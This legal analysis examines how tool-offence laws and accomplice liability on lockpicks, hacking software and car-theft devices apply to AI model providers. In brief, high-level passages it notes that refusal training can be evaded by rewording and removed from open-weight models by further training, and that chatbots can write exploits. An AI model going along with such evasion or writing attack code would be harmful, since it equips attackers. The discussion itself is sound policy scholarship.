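# When is supplying a dual-use tool a crime? Knowledge and likelihood tests applied to AI model providers

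## What a tool offence is, and why AI providers are a hard case

A person commits a tool offence by making, possessing or supplying a thing that others use for crimes, whether or not one of those crimes follows. Legislatures have created such offences for lockpicks, car-theft devices, drug paraphernalia and hacking software. Most of these tools are dual-use, meaning they also have lawful uses, so the statutes rarely ban them outright. They make guilt depend on what the supplier wanted, knew, believed or ought to have suspected, and they differ a good deal on which of these is enough. Lawyers now ask the same question about suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a very wide range of tasks and were not built for any one of them.

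A supplier of a dual-use tool could be a shopkeeper who sells a set of lockpicks to a stranger, a developer who advertises remote-access software (a program that lets one computer control another) on a forum where members trade stolen passwords, or a company that offers a chatbot to a billion people.

Any of the three may have equipped a criminal. The developer looks the guiltiest because of its choice of customers, although the software may be identical to the program that an office's IT staff use to repair laptops remotely. The shopkeeper knows nothing about the man at the counter. The company differs from both. It knows very little about most users when they sign up, but it can be sure that some are fraudsters, and it can read users' requests once they start typing.

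### Two routes to a supplier

The older route is accomplice liability, guilt for helping or encouraging a crime that someone else commits. In English law the accomplice is guilty of the same offence as the person who carries it out, so whoever provides the gun for a bank robbery is guilty of the robbery. In *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court (Lords Hughes and Toulson, 2016) set out what the prosecution must prove. Someone must have committed the crime, and the supplier must have intentionally assisted or encouraged it, knowing whatever existing facts made it criminal. In 1950, a court quashed the convictions of two solicitors who had handled the sale of a house above the legal maximum price, because they did not know that the buyer had paid an extra £250 in advance.

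The supplier need not know every detail, however. A man who guided a car to a country inn, knowing that the men in it planned a violent attack there, was guilty even though he did not know they would use a bomb. The supplier also need not always want the crime to happen. Hughes and Toulson gave the arms supplier as a possible example of someone who intends to help without wishing for a particular offence, since it may be uncertain at the time of the sale what the buyer will do.

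American federal law requires something closer to purpose. The current authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The suit was civil, but its outcome depended on the criminal law of aiding and abetting, because a federal statute shields gun makers from most such claims unless they have knowingly broken a gun law. The Court threw the case out, reasoning that an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse her goods, and that a manufacturer that knows some unidentified dealers break the law is showing indifference, not assisting them.

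The Court contrasted this with the case of a 1940s mail-order pharmacy that sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was getting at least 300 times the usual amount of the drug. The pharmacy also offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more and carried on after official warnings. On those facts, the pharmacy had become a participant in the doctor's crime, even though the goods it sold were lawful.

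A tool offence makes the supply itself a crime. To convict a shop of supplying lock picks, for example, the prosecution need not find a burglary or trace the picks used in it back to the shop. The Council of Europe explained the reasoning in its commentary on the Cybercrime Convention of 2001. People who want to attack computers need tools, and their demand can create a black market, so the criminal law should address the danger "at the source", before any attack. The commentary cited a 1929 treaty on counterfeit currency as a precedent. Suppliers are punished only for the supply. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the hacking-tool offence carries at most two years in prison, whatever the hacker goes on to do.

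This makes prosecution easier in one respect, but it puts more weight on the seller's state of mind. Without evidence of a burglary, very little else separates a criminal sale of lockpicks from an ordinary one.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers call this mental element *mens rea* and rank its forms from most to least blameworthy. The same sale of lockpicks can fall under any of them, depending on the seller's state of mind. Much of the English-language vocabulary comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state criminal law that the American Law Institute issued in 1962. It has four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these and requires no guilty mind. German law also recognises conditional intent, which counts as intent even though the defendant did not aim at the result.

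| Mental state | What the prosecution must prove | The lockpick sale |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The supplier wanted the crime to happen, or acted in order to help it happen | The shopkeeper sells the set to a burglar in return for a share of the takings. |
| Specific knowledge | The supplier knew that this user was committing or would commit a crime | The customer mentions the flat he will rob tonight, and the shopkeeper, who does not care either way, takes his money. |
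| Conditional intent | The supplier saw the crime as possible and accepted it | The shopkeeper thinks the man may be a burglar and is content to make the sale even if he is. |
| Recklessness | The supplier consciously took an unjustified risk | The shopkeeper suspects the man, hopes for the best and sells without asking a single question. |
| Negligence | The supplier should have seen the risk and did not | The man asks how to leave no scratches on a neighbour's door, and the shopkeeper, half listening, suspects nothing. |
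| Strict liability | Only the act | The law forbids sales to anyone but licensed locksmiths, and an excellent forged licence fools the shopkeeper. |

Conditional intent and recklessness are easy to confuse because both involve a supplier who sees the danger and goes ahead. Conditional intent depends on the supplier's attitude to the result, while recklessness, as the *Model Penal Code* defines it, depends on whether the risk was so substantial and unjustifiable that ignoring it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A supplier with a good reason for taking a risk may therefore not be found reckless.

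If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. It reserves strict liability for minor offences unless a legislature plainly intends otherwise. The New Hampshire General Court enacted this scheme in *General Requirements of Culpability*, which requires one of the four mental states for every felony and misdemeanour and allows conviction without one only for a "violation".

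A person is wilfully blind if he strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, like the shopkeeper who cuts the customer off before he can say whose door it is. Many courts treat this as knowledge. The Code reaches much the same result with a different test, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

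General awareness means knowing that some users will commit crimes with the tool, without knowing which ones. It has no settled place in the ranking of mental states. A shopkeeper who has sold lockpicks for twenty years may be as certain that some customers will commit crimes as a seller with specific knowledge is about a particular customer. The Supreme Court in the gun case treated general awareness as far short of what an accomplice needs, but that ruling was about accomplices, and a legislature writing a tool offence is free to decide otherwise.

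Some legislatures have chosen a likelihood test, under which a supplier is guilty if it believed, knew or should have suspected that criminal use was likely. The level of fault required depends on the verb. "Believed" refers to what the supplier actually thought and comes close to knowledge, while "should have suspected" is a form of negligence.

### Three questions inside one test

Legislators often combine three separate questions in a single phrase: what the tool is for, what the supplier believed, and how likely criminal use is.

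The answers can differ. Suppose the shopkeeper is convinced that her customer is a burglar, when he is in fact a locksmith. She believes a crime is likely, but the actual probability is zero. She is guilty under a rule about belief and not guilty under a rule about actual probability. If the customer is instead a burglar posing as a locksmith, and she believes him, the results are reversed. What lockpicks are for is a separate question in both cases.

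The Council of Europe's drafters debated at length whether to cover only devices made exclusively for crime. They rejected that as too narrow because it could make proof so difficult that prosecutors would rarely succeed. They also rejected covering every device and relying on the supplier's intent alone. They settled on devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for computer offences, and also required a direct intent that someone use the device for such an offence. According to the commentary, the design requirement alone should usually exclude dual-use devices. A prosecutor must therefore prove both the device's objective design or adaptation and the supplier's intent.

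One limb of the British offence combines belief and likelihood in a single test. A supplier who believes that an article is likely to assist in hacking commits the offence, whatever the article was designed for. The forum developer with an ordinary remote-access program could therefore have a good answer to the charge under the Convention's design test but a poor one in an English court.

### What a provider controls

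A provider is anyone who makes an AI model available to others, as a hosted service or as a download. How much control the provider has depends largely on which it chose.

Before release, the developer controls what goes into the model. A model is a very large set of numerical parameters, which the developer adjusts by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it. Leaving out technical writing on pathogens, for example, makes the model less able to help with that subject. The developer then uses refusal training, which gives the model examples of harmful requests being declined, such as requests for malware, until it tends to decline new ones too. Users can get round this tendency by rewording or disguising what they want. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated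 attackers in tests got past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts.

Developers therefore add further safeguards after release, such as usage monitoring, which means checking prompts, outputs or accounts for signs of misuse. Software does most of this, flagging suspicious requests or patterns across many requests, and staff may then look at the account. The provider can ban the user, retrain the model or take it offline. It can do all this because a hosted model runs on computers that the provider, or someone working for it, controls, and the user gets only the answers.

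An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or alter outside the provider's control. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what, while nobody can recall a published file. Once the file is published, the developer can no longer monitor or ban the people who run it. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user with modest skill can remove that by training the model a little more. Gaps in the training data are harder to undo because the user has to supply the missing knowledge, though a determined user may manage that too.

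Some control over an open-weight model may pass to cloud companies that host it for their own customers. These companies are providers too, and can monitor their customers and ban them. But a user who runs the model on a private machine has no provider. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the safety report's February 2026 edition, singles out open-weight models because their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

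### Where the old tests strain

A test based on what a tool was designed for is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Panattoni's *Generative AI and criminal law* (2025), describes large generative models by their flexibility and their "wide range of distinctive tasks". A mainstream chatbot is not designed *primarily* for crime, however many criminals use it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, makes a similar point about accomplices, which is that widespread legitimate use makes it difficult to show that a provider intended the unlawful use.

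That answer is less certain when someone has altered a model for criminals to use. Panattoni suggests that people who purposely build and offer such a system, for example one for making fake nude images of real people, might be liable as accomplices in their users' crimes. For everyone else, she argues that making the technical means of a crime available cannot by itself justify blame, and that blaming people for that alone would criminalise neutral behaviour.

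Tests of belief are hard to apply to AI providers because their users are numerous and anonymous. A developer who supplies a tool on a forum can judge the audience from the discussion there, and a shopkeeper can talk briefly with a customer, but a chatbot company starts with only an email address. A lockpick seller never sees the lock, however, while a hosted provider's systems receive the request in the user's own words. The provider may therefore later learn far more than a shopkeeper about what the user is doing.

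Scale also makes some criminal use practically certain. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knowingly causes a result if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. A company with a billion users can hardly doubt that its chatbot will help someone commit fraud, but it cannot say this of any particular user, and for most users the chance is tiny. Whether the company "knows" its chatbot will be used for crime, or thinks this "likely", therefore depends on whether the test applies to its users as a whole or to each one individually. Legislators who had shop sales in mind had little reason to specify which.

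The last difficulty is that an AI model can do part of the offender's work. A lockpick doesn't change after it is sold, and the burglar supplies the skill, whereas a model composes something new for each request, such as a message in the style of the victim's bank or a program to exploit a particular flaw. *Artificial Guilt?* describes generative AI as blurring the line between a tool and an independent actor, and stresses that the same input may not produce the same output twice. Panattoni prefers to see the harm as the result of developers, users and the system interacting in a way that no single person controls.

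Both accounts make it hard to find a guilty mind. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, calls part of this difficulty the problem of "many hands": programmers, engineers, companies and users all contribute, and perhaps none of them foresaw the result. He writes about war crimes and other atrocities, where the law has deliberately set the threshold high, but even there he reports proposals to lower it to negligence, or to strict liability for exceptionally dangerous uses. Ordinary criminal law could face similar pressure.

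It is also unclear when a company that hosts a chatbot supplies a tool. A shop supplies a lockpick once, and a court can ask what the shopkeeper believed at that moment. A hosted chatbot stays under the company's control and responds thousands of times a second. In the British hacking-tool offence, an "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so each piece of attack code a chatbot writes is arguably a separate article. On that reading, the company supplies the code when the chatbot answers, and very probably no one at the company knows about the request at that point.

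## Hacking-tool laws

Under most hacking-tool laws, guilt depends on what a program is for, what its supplier wanted, or both. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 goes further and covers a supplier who wanted no crime and sold an ordinary program, if the supplier believed that criminal use was likely.

Parliament added the section in 2006 to target the online market in hacking tools, and it came into force in October 2008. It covers only tools for offences under the same Act: accessing a computer without authority (section 1), impairing a computer, for instance by flooding a website with traffic until it fails (section 3), and unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to interests such as human welfare or national security (section 3ZA).

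### Three ways to commit the British offence

Under subsection (1) of *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article with the intention that someone use it to commit a computer misuse offence. A person who makes a program with that intention can be guilty before anyone else has seen it. Any kind of article can qualify, and the textbook chapter *Computer misuse offences* gives a screwdriver and a password as examples of things a hacker could use.

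Subsection (3) originally covered only people who obtained such articles with a view to supplying them for use in crime. In 2015 Parliament extended it to people who obtain an article to use in crime themselves, because an EU directive required it. Possession alone is still not an offence.

Subsection (2), the belief limb, covers supplying and offering to supply, but not making. A researcher who writes an attack program and keeps it on her own machine commits no offence under this limb. If she publishes it believing that it is likely to be used for an attack, she may be guilty even if she does not want that to happen.

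*Computer misuse offences* places belief between suspicion and knowledge. A supplier who only suspects misuse is therefore not guilty, and neither is one who has never wondered who the customers are, however obvious the danger would be to anyone else.

Under the government's Explanatory Notes to the 2006 amendment, if a person supplies many articles, the prosecution must prove the belief about one or more particular articles. Believing that a certain proportion would go to hackers is not enough. On this reading, a seller of mass-market software who expects fifty of a thousand copies to reach hackers, but does not know which fifty, is not guilty.

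### The dispute over "likely"

In 2004, an all-party group of MPs advised the government not to legislate on hacking tools. The proposal to do so alarmed people outside Parliament because security researchers and penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, write and share the same programs that criminals use (MacEwan, 2008, *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*).

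Hazel Blears, then a Home Office minister, tabled the amendment that made belief sufficient. When MPs asked her in March 2006 what "likely" meant, she said the word was "pretty well known in our legal system". The Home Office then wrote in a letter, which the Earl of Northesk read to the House of Lords in July, that it meant "more likely than not". In October Lord Bassam told the Lords, for the government, that it reflected a belief in "a strong possibility". English courts may consult a minister's clear statement to Parliament when a statute is ambiguous, but here the government gave two different meanings.

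The government narrowed the clause during the year so that the likelihood test applied only to people who supplied tools, and no longer to those who made them. Open Rights Group welcomed that change in *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences* (2006) but still considered the clause fundamentally flawed. It quoted Lord Lawson, who argued that anything with a malign use, such as a fast car, is likely to be used malignly by someone. On that view the test covers everything that can be misused, so it hardly limits the offence.

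Lawson's objection is strong if the question is whether anyone at all will misuse a program, but much weaker if it is whether the person receiving a particular copy will, which is how the Explanatory Notes treat a supplier of many articles. It is unclear from the notes how this applies to a single file on a website that a hundred thousand strangers download. MacEwan raised a related doubt about password-recovery software. Its seller knows that thieves can use it, but he could not see when that general knowledge would become a belief about a specific case. He thought the government at least wanted suppliers to think carefully about their customers.

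### The prosecutors' guidance

Ministers promised that guidance for prosecutors would clear this up. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, published it on 31 December 2007. *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, noted that the guidance left out the Home Office's 50 per cent reading of "likely".

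The current version, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, acknowledges that the Act leaves "likely" undefined. Prosecutors should look at what the article does and at what thought, if any, the suspect gave to who would use it. A tool that went to a closed, vetted list of security professionals looks different from one that its author posted openly. The guidance then lists five questions:

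- Did someone develop the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a hacking offence?
- Is it available on a wide commercial scale, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installation base?
- How did the context in which the offender used it compare with its original purpose?

Three of these concern the product's place in the market, and another reintroduces design, which Parliament had left out of the belief limb. Together they make it very unlikely that prosecutors would charge the publisher of a popular program. But they are poor evidence of what a defendant believed, because the distributor of a hugely popular scanning tool may be more certain than anyone that hackers have it.

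Within days, readers of Light Blue Touchpaper pointed out other problems. A new tool has no installation base, and many security programs are free, so nobody sells them through any channel. One reader noted that a tool cannot be made both "primarily" and "solely" for crime. Another had already taken down a page of security tools and doubted that it would return before the courts or the authorities gave a clearer answer. The post itself made the most important legal point, that the questions guide the decision to charge but do not bind the court that decides guilt.

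The CPS revised its guidance in 2020, adding factors such as the damage to the victim and the offender's attempts to hide. A group of academics and lawyers had recommended that prosecutors also weigh the suspect's motives, including whether he was trying to prevent crime or expose a security flaw. CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) objected that the revision still did not adopt this recommendation in full, and argued that only a change in the law would protect researchers.

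The government's answer to researchers has been that prosecutors will leave them alone. In January 2025 the Earl of Erroll, who had opposed the clause in 2006, recalled ministers telling the Lords that good people would be committing an offence but that the authorities would ignore it (speech republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also claimed that the tool provisions contained nothing about intention, which is true only of the belief limb.

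A UK reform now in preparation would probably not help tool suppliers much, because it reportedly would not protect someone who publishes a scanner. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans in May 2026, reported that ministers intend a statutory defence only for researchers prosecuted for scanning internet-facing systems. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, held by about 300 people, would qualify. They would have to do the tests themselves, and the plans did not address whether work by an AI agent would count.

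In a Lords debate in March 2026, one peer opposed an amendment on the Act, arguing that AI and industrialised attacks were changing the threat so quickly that the amendment could let malicious people escape (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

### Few prosecutions, and none that settles the word

MacEwan counted 214 prosecutions and 161 convictions under the whole Computer Misuse Act in England and Wales from 1990 to 2006, before section 3A took effect. Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* continues the series to 2015, when prosecutions reached 57 for the year, but does not separate the tool offence from the others. No appeal court appears to have ruled on what "likely" means in the belief limb.

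The CPS guidance mentions one defendant, Lewys Martin, who admitted a section 3A offence. He took part in attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and pleaded guilty under four sections of the Act. His case reveals little about someone who only supplies a tool, because he was an attacker and the summary does not identify which part of section 3A he breached.

Prosecutors often have better options than section 3A. Adam Mudd sold an attack program to people who used it in many of 1.7 million attacks, but he also used it himself, and the CPS summary records guilty pleas under sections 1 and 3. Under fraud law, supplying an article for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, compared with two under section 3A, and the guidance suggests that a prosecutor may choose the offence with the higher sentence. The small number of section 3A cases is therefore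 weak evidence that its wording is harmless, since prosecutors may not have needed it.

### The design test in international law

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, often called the Budapest Convention, applies tests of both primary design and direct intent to the production, sale, import, distribution and possession of devices, and covers only acts "without right". For passwords and access codes, only the intent test applies, since a password is the same object whoever holds it.

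Article 6 also expressly excludes liability when the purpose is lawful, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The Council's commentary gives the example of "cracking-devices" that companies build to test their own products. States may opt out of most of the article, as long as they still punish the sale and distribution of passwords.

Article 7 of the EU's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems uses almost the same formula as the Budapest Convention but does not require states to criminalise possession. Under the directive's recital on tools, even a program that is particularly suitable for an attack may have been made for a legitimate purpose, so its suitability does not prove that it was designed for one. The supplier must also have a direct intent that someone use it for crime. Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General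 Assembly adopted in December 2024, repeats the Budapest model, including the exclusion for authorised testing. The UN convention takes effect after forty states have ratified it.

Britain's belief limb is broader than any of these texts require, since it has neither a design test nor a requirement of intent.

### Germany's purpose test

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, enacted in 2007, caused similar alarm. It punishes anyone who prepares a data-spying or interception offence by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a computer program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Other sections apply the same rule to data tampering and computer sabotage. The maximum sentence is two years. The legislature wrote "purpose" without the Convention's word "primarily", and did not expressly exempt researchers.

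Three people challenged the section before the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a firm that tested clients' security, an academic who gave students access to security tools, and a private Linux user. In May 2009, the Court declined to hear their complaints because the section did not expose them to a real risk of punishment (2 BvR 2233/07). The Court's reasoning narrowed the law, perhaps more than a ruling in their favour would have.

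The Court reasoned that a program meets the statutory test only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for the listed crimes. That intention must also be visible in the program's form or in the maker's sales policy and advertising. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the section.

The firm also collected genuine malware from the internet for its tests, and this malware did meet the offence's test for the tool. But the offence also requires preparing a crime, and the Court held that the firm was not doing so because its clients had given it permission to attack their systems. A supplier who passes genuine malware to strangers is in a weaker position, particularly as many German lawyers accept conditional intent as sufficient.

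### American device statutes

No US federal statute makes it a general offence to supply hacking software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who send code that damages a computer and people who traffic in passwords with intent to defraud, but not people who merely sell attack programs. Prosecutors have instead used statutes on particular kinds of device, along with accomplice liability.

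18 U.S.C. 2512, part of the wiretapping law of 1968, comes closest to a design test. It prohibits making, possessing, selling or shipping a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The Senate committee that prepared the law gave the example of a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. To be guilty, a seller must know, or have reason to know, that the device's design makes it primarily useful for this purpose, but need not know anything about the buyer's plans.

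Advertising an ordinary device for secret interception can be a crime in itself. Prosecutors have also applied the section to software. In 2014 Hammad Akbar, who sold a phone-monitoring app called StealthGenie, pleaded guilty to selling and advertising an interception device and paid a $500,000 fine.

A second statute, 18 U.S.C. 1029, covers equipment for making counterfeit payment cards and other access devices. The equipment must be "designed or primarily used" for making access devices, and the defendant must act knowingly and with intent to defraud. The phrase "primarily used" makes the test depend partly on what customers do with the equipment, so its legal status could change as its customers change.

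The third, 17 U.S.C. 1201, covers tools that circumvent the digital locks on copyright works. A tool is unlawful if it is primarily designed for circumvention, if it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. Supplying such a tool is a crime only if the supplier acts wilfully and for financial gain. Narrow exemptions cover encryption research and security testing.

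Section 1201 also applies to a "component, or part" of a product. In a 2004 civil case, 321 Studios argued in its defense that only about five per cent of its DVD-copying software dealt with the discs' digital locks. A federal court in California rejected that defense because the statute prohibits the offending part even when the rest is lawful.

### Sellers of remote-access tools

The prosecution of Taylor Huddleston, a software developer from Arkansas, shows how American prosecutors proceed without a specific offence of supplying hacking tools. Huddleston wrote the remote-access program NanoCore and sold it on Hack Forums, a website popular with novice hackers. NanoCore could record keystrokes, collect passwords and secretly operate a webcam. The Justice Department linked it to more than 100,000 infections or attempted infections. Huddleston pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting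 computer intrusions and was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

Huddleston hadn't broken into anyone's computer. Kevin Poulsen reported in the Daily Beast (*FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, 2017) that Huddleston presented the program as an inexpensive tool for lawful remote administration and disabled the copies of buyers he caught hacking. But the market he chose, and features such as hidden webcam control, suggested an unlawful purpose. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much disabling those copies counted in his favour.

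Colton Grubbs made the same public claim for LuminosityLink, which he sold for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers, but the evidence against him was stronger. His marketing emphasised that buyers could install the program without the computer's owner noticing and stop security software from removing it. In his plea agreement, he admitted that he knew some customers were controlling victims' computers without permission, and that he and others had helped customers who wanted to do this. He was also charged with laundering money and hiding evidence, and he went to prison for 30 months in 2018.

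The Supreme Court's distinction between the ordinary merchant and the mail-order pharmacy explains why these details mattered. A customer list that included some hackers would have shown general awareness, but advice on breaking into a stranger's computer is assistance with a particular crime, and advertising concealment suggests that the seller wanted such customers.

### The rules side by side

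| Law | Act | Tool test | Mental state | Burden | Security research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, s.3A(1) | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | None | Intent that someone use it for a hacking offence | Prosecution | No exception |
| UK, s.3A(2) | Supplying, offering | None | Belief that such use is likely | Prosecution | No exception; prosecutors weigh legitimate use before charging |
| UK, s.3A(3) | Obtaining | None | Intent to use it for a hacking offence, or a view to its supply for one | Prosecution | No exception |
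| Budapest Convention, Art. 6; UN Convention, Art. 11 | Making, selling, obtaining, distributing, possessing | Designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences; none for passwords | Intent, plus intent that someone use it for crime | Left to national law | Excludes authorised testing and protection |
| EU Directive 2013/40, Art. 7 | As above, without possession | As above | As above | Left to national law | Acts "without right" only; recital on testing tools |
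| Germany, s.202c | Preparing an offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program | The program's purpose is the offence | Intent; conditional intent probably enough | Prosecution | None in the text; the 2009 ruling excludes dual-use tools |
| US, 18 U.S.C. 2512 | Making, possessing, selling, shipping, advertising | Design primarily useful for secret interception | Intentional act; knowledge or reason to know of the design | Prosecution | None; exceptions for communications companies and government work |
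| US, 18 U.S.C. 1029(a)(4) | Making, trafficking, possessing | Designed or primarily used to make access devices | Knowledge and intent to defraud | Prosecution | None, but honest research lacks intent to defraud |
| US, 17 U.S.C. 1201 and 1204 | Making, importing, offering, trafficking | Design, limited other use, or marketing | Wilful, for financial gain | Prosecution; the defendant raises exemptions | Narrow exemptions |

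### A chatbot that can write exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software, usually to gain control of it. General-purpose AI models can now do much of the work of writing one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

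These rules can all cover a developer who retrains an open-weight model to write malware and advertises it on a forum for data thieves. Under the British law, he has adapted an article with criminal intent, and under the Convention, he has adapted a program primarily for crime. In Germany, his changes and his advertising would reveal the criminal purpose. An American prosecutor could charge him as an accomplice once a customer had broken into a computer.

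A company offering a mainstream chatbot is safe under the Convention, the Directive and the UN treaty because it didn't build the model primarily for hacking and doesn't want its users to hack, and either fact alone is enough.

An exploit that the chatbot writes is harder to classify, because it may be a program with no obvious use except hacking. If the company "produces" the exploit, the design test may be met, and the company would then avoid the offence only because it lacked intent. Germany's Constitutional Court looked for the intention of whoever developed the program, but here a model wrote it in response to a request. A court might have to look at the user's purpose instead, though a penetration tester and a thief can ask for identical code.

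Britain's belief limb is the one that could apply to the company, depending on what counts as the "article". If the article is the whole model, Lord Lawson's reading would make the company's directors guilty from the first day. If it is each separate exploit, they will usually not be guilty, and the Explanatory Notes support that narrower approach. The answer also depends on the form of release, since only an open-weight developer hands over the model itself. The CPS questions would protect a famous company in either case, but would protect a small laboratory releasing its first model less.

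The American device statutes pose little danger to the chatbot as a whole, because it is not primarily useful for interception or primarily used to make payment cards. Section 1201's rule on parts of products looks more threatening, because the ability to write code that breaks a digital lock might count as a "part". But in the DVD case, the court could identify the portion of the software that unlocked the discs. A model's ability to write such code is spread across parameters that also serve its other abilities, so there may be no part to identify.

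The remaining kind of evidence is customer support for hackers, which led to Grubbs's conviction. A mainstream company does not advertise to hackers, but its chatbot may well give them this support by explaining why an exploit failed and how to fix it. The advice that Grubbs and his helpers gave was evidence of what they wanted, but a chatbot's advice, even if it helps the hacker just as much, is not evidence of what anyone at the company intends.

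## Lockpicks, car-theft devices, drug paraphernalia and exploit exports

Burglars' tools raised the same problem long before hacking software did, since a crowbar is as useful to a carpenter as to a thief. In English law, section 25 of the Theft Act 1968 makes it an offence for a person away from home to have with him any article for use in a burglary or theft. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

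The offence depends on the defendant's intention while he has the article. In *R v Ellames* (1974), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had equipment used in a robbery, because the robbery was over and the section concerns future use. The Court added that prosecutors need not identify a particular planned theft, and that the defendant may intend someone else to use the article. A courier taking lockpicks to a burglar is therefore guilty, but a shopkeeper who sells the same picks to a stranger, merely suspecting that he is a burglar, is not.

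### Lockpicks

California's Penal Code applies a similar test to people who carry picklocks and crowbars, but a lower one to people who make them. Anyone who makes, alters or repairs a tool commits a misdemeanour if they have reason to believe that someone intends to use it in a crime. Sellers of lockpicks must record the buyer's name, address and identity document, and keep the record for a year.

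Virginia also requires intent but makes it easier to prove. Possession of burglars' tools by anyone except a licensed dealer is prima facie evidence of intent to commit burglary, robbery or larceny, so it can support a conviction if nothing contradicts it. Because the offence is a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years, people who are not licensed dealers have a strong incentive to explain why they have such tools.

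Section 351 of Canada's Criminal Code used to go further, punishing people for possessing an instrument suitable for break-ins if the circumstances supported a reasonable inference that someone had used it, or meant to use it, for that purpose. The defendant had to prove any lawful excuse. In 2018 Parliament removed both the inference test and the defendant's burden of proof, and prosecutors must now prove that the person knew of the criminal use or the plan for it.

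A US postal statute, 39 U.S.C. 3002a, bars locksmithing devices from the mail unless the addressee is a lock manufacturer or distributor, a genuine locksmith or repossessor, or a vehicle manufacturer or dealer. It is a crime to knowingly mail one to anyone else. The sender therefore has to find out who the customer is, but doesn't have to predict how the customer will use the device.

This rule is easy to apply and fairly crude. It bars mailing lockpicks to a hobbyist who picks locks for sport but allows mailing them to a locksmith who burgles houses. The statute covers only the mail, so a shop can still send the hobbyist a set by private courier.

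### Car-theft devices

Britain has recently moved in the opposite direction from Canada. Car thieves use electronic devices to jam the signal from a key, or to relay it from inside the owner's house to the car outside. The Metropolitan Police estimates that such devices are used in about 60 per cent of vehicle thefts in London. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), the problem with section 25 and the related conspiracy offences was that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant intended to steal a vehicle.

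Section 149 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* removes that requirement. It creates one offence of possessing an electronic device and another of importing, making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply one. Both apply if the circumstances "give rise to a reasonable suspicion that the device will be used" for vehicle theft, theft from a vehicle or taking a vehicle without authority. The maximum sentence is five years, compared with two years for supplying hacking tools under the Computer Misuse Act.

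Suppose a trader sells signal amplifiers for cash, with the labels removed, to buyers who ask which cars the devices open. The prosecution proves the sale and the circumstances, and need not begin by proving anything about the trader's state of mind. The test is objective because it depends on what a reasonable person would conclude.

The trader has a defence if he did not intend or suspect that anyone would use the device for such a crime. Section 150 puts only an evidential burden on him, which means he must produce enough evidence to make the point a real issue. He might testify that he thought his buyers were key-repair technicians, and show invoices from garages. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did intend or suspect the criminal use.

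In a contested case, then, the offence depends on whether the defendant actually suspected criminal use. That is a lower standard than the belief required by the second limb of the hacking-tool offence, but a higher one than the minister in charge of the bill, Diana Johnson, suggested. She told a committee of MPs that the prosecution would have to show that the defendant "had reasonable grounds to suspect" criminal use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate*. On her account, a trader who had such grounds but suspected nothing would be guilty, whereas the wording Parliament enacted protects him.

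Johnson justified the reverse burden by saying the devices have "few legitimate uses". That is true of a relay amplifier, but the Act does not define "electronic device", and a phone or laptop is one too. Ministers deliberately left the term open so that thieves could not escape the law by inventing a new device. Only the circumstances protect the owner of an ordinary laptop. A chatbot used over the internet is probably not an electronic device, but a computer with a model installed on it clearly is.

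Neither section was in force in the official text as of August 2026. Both need regulations from the Home Secretary to take effect, and the regulations that brought other parts of the Act into force on 29 June did not include them. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a July list by the law firm DWF, also showed the vehicle-device offences as awaiting commencement. *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, published by NVCRP, an industry-funded partnership against car crime, was therefore premature in saying that making or possessing the devices "is now a criminal offence".

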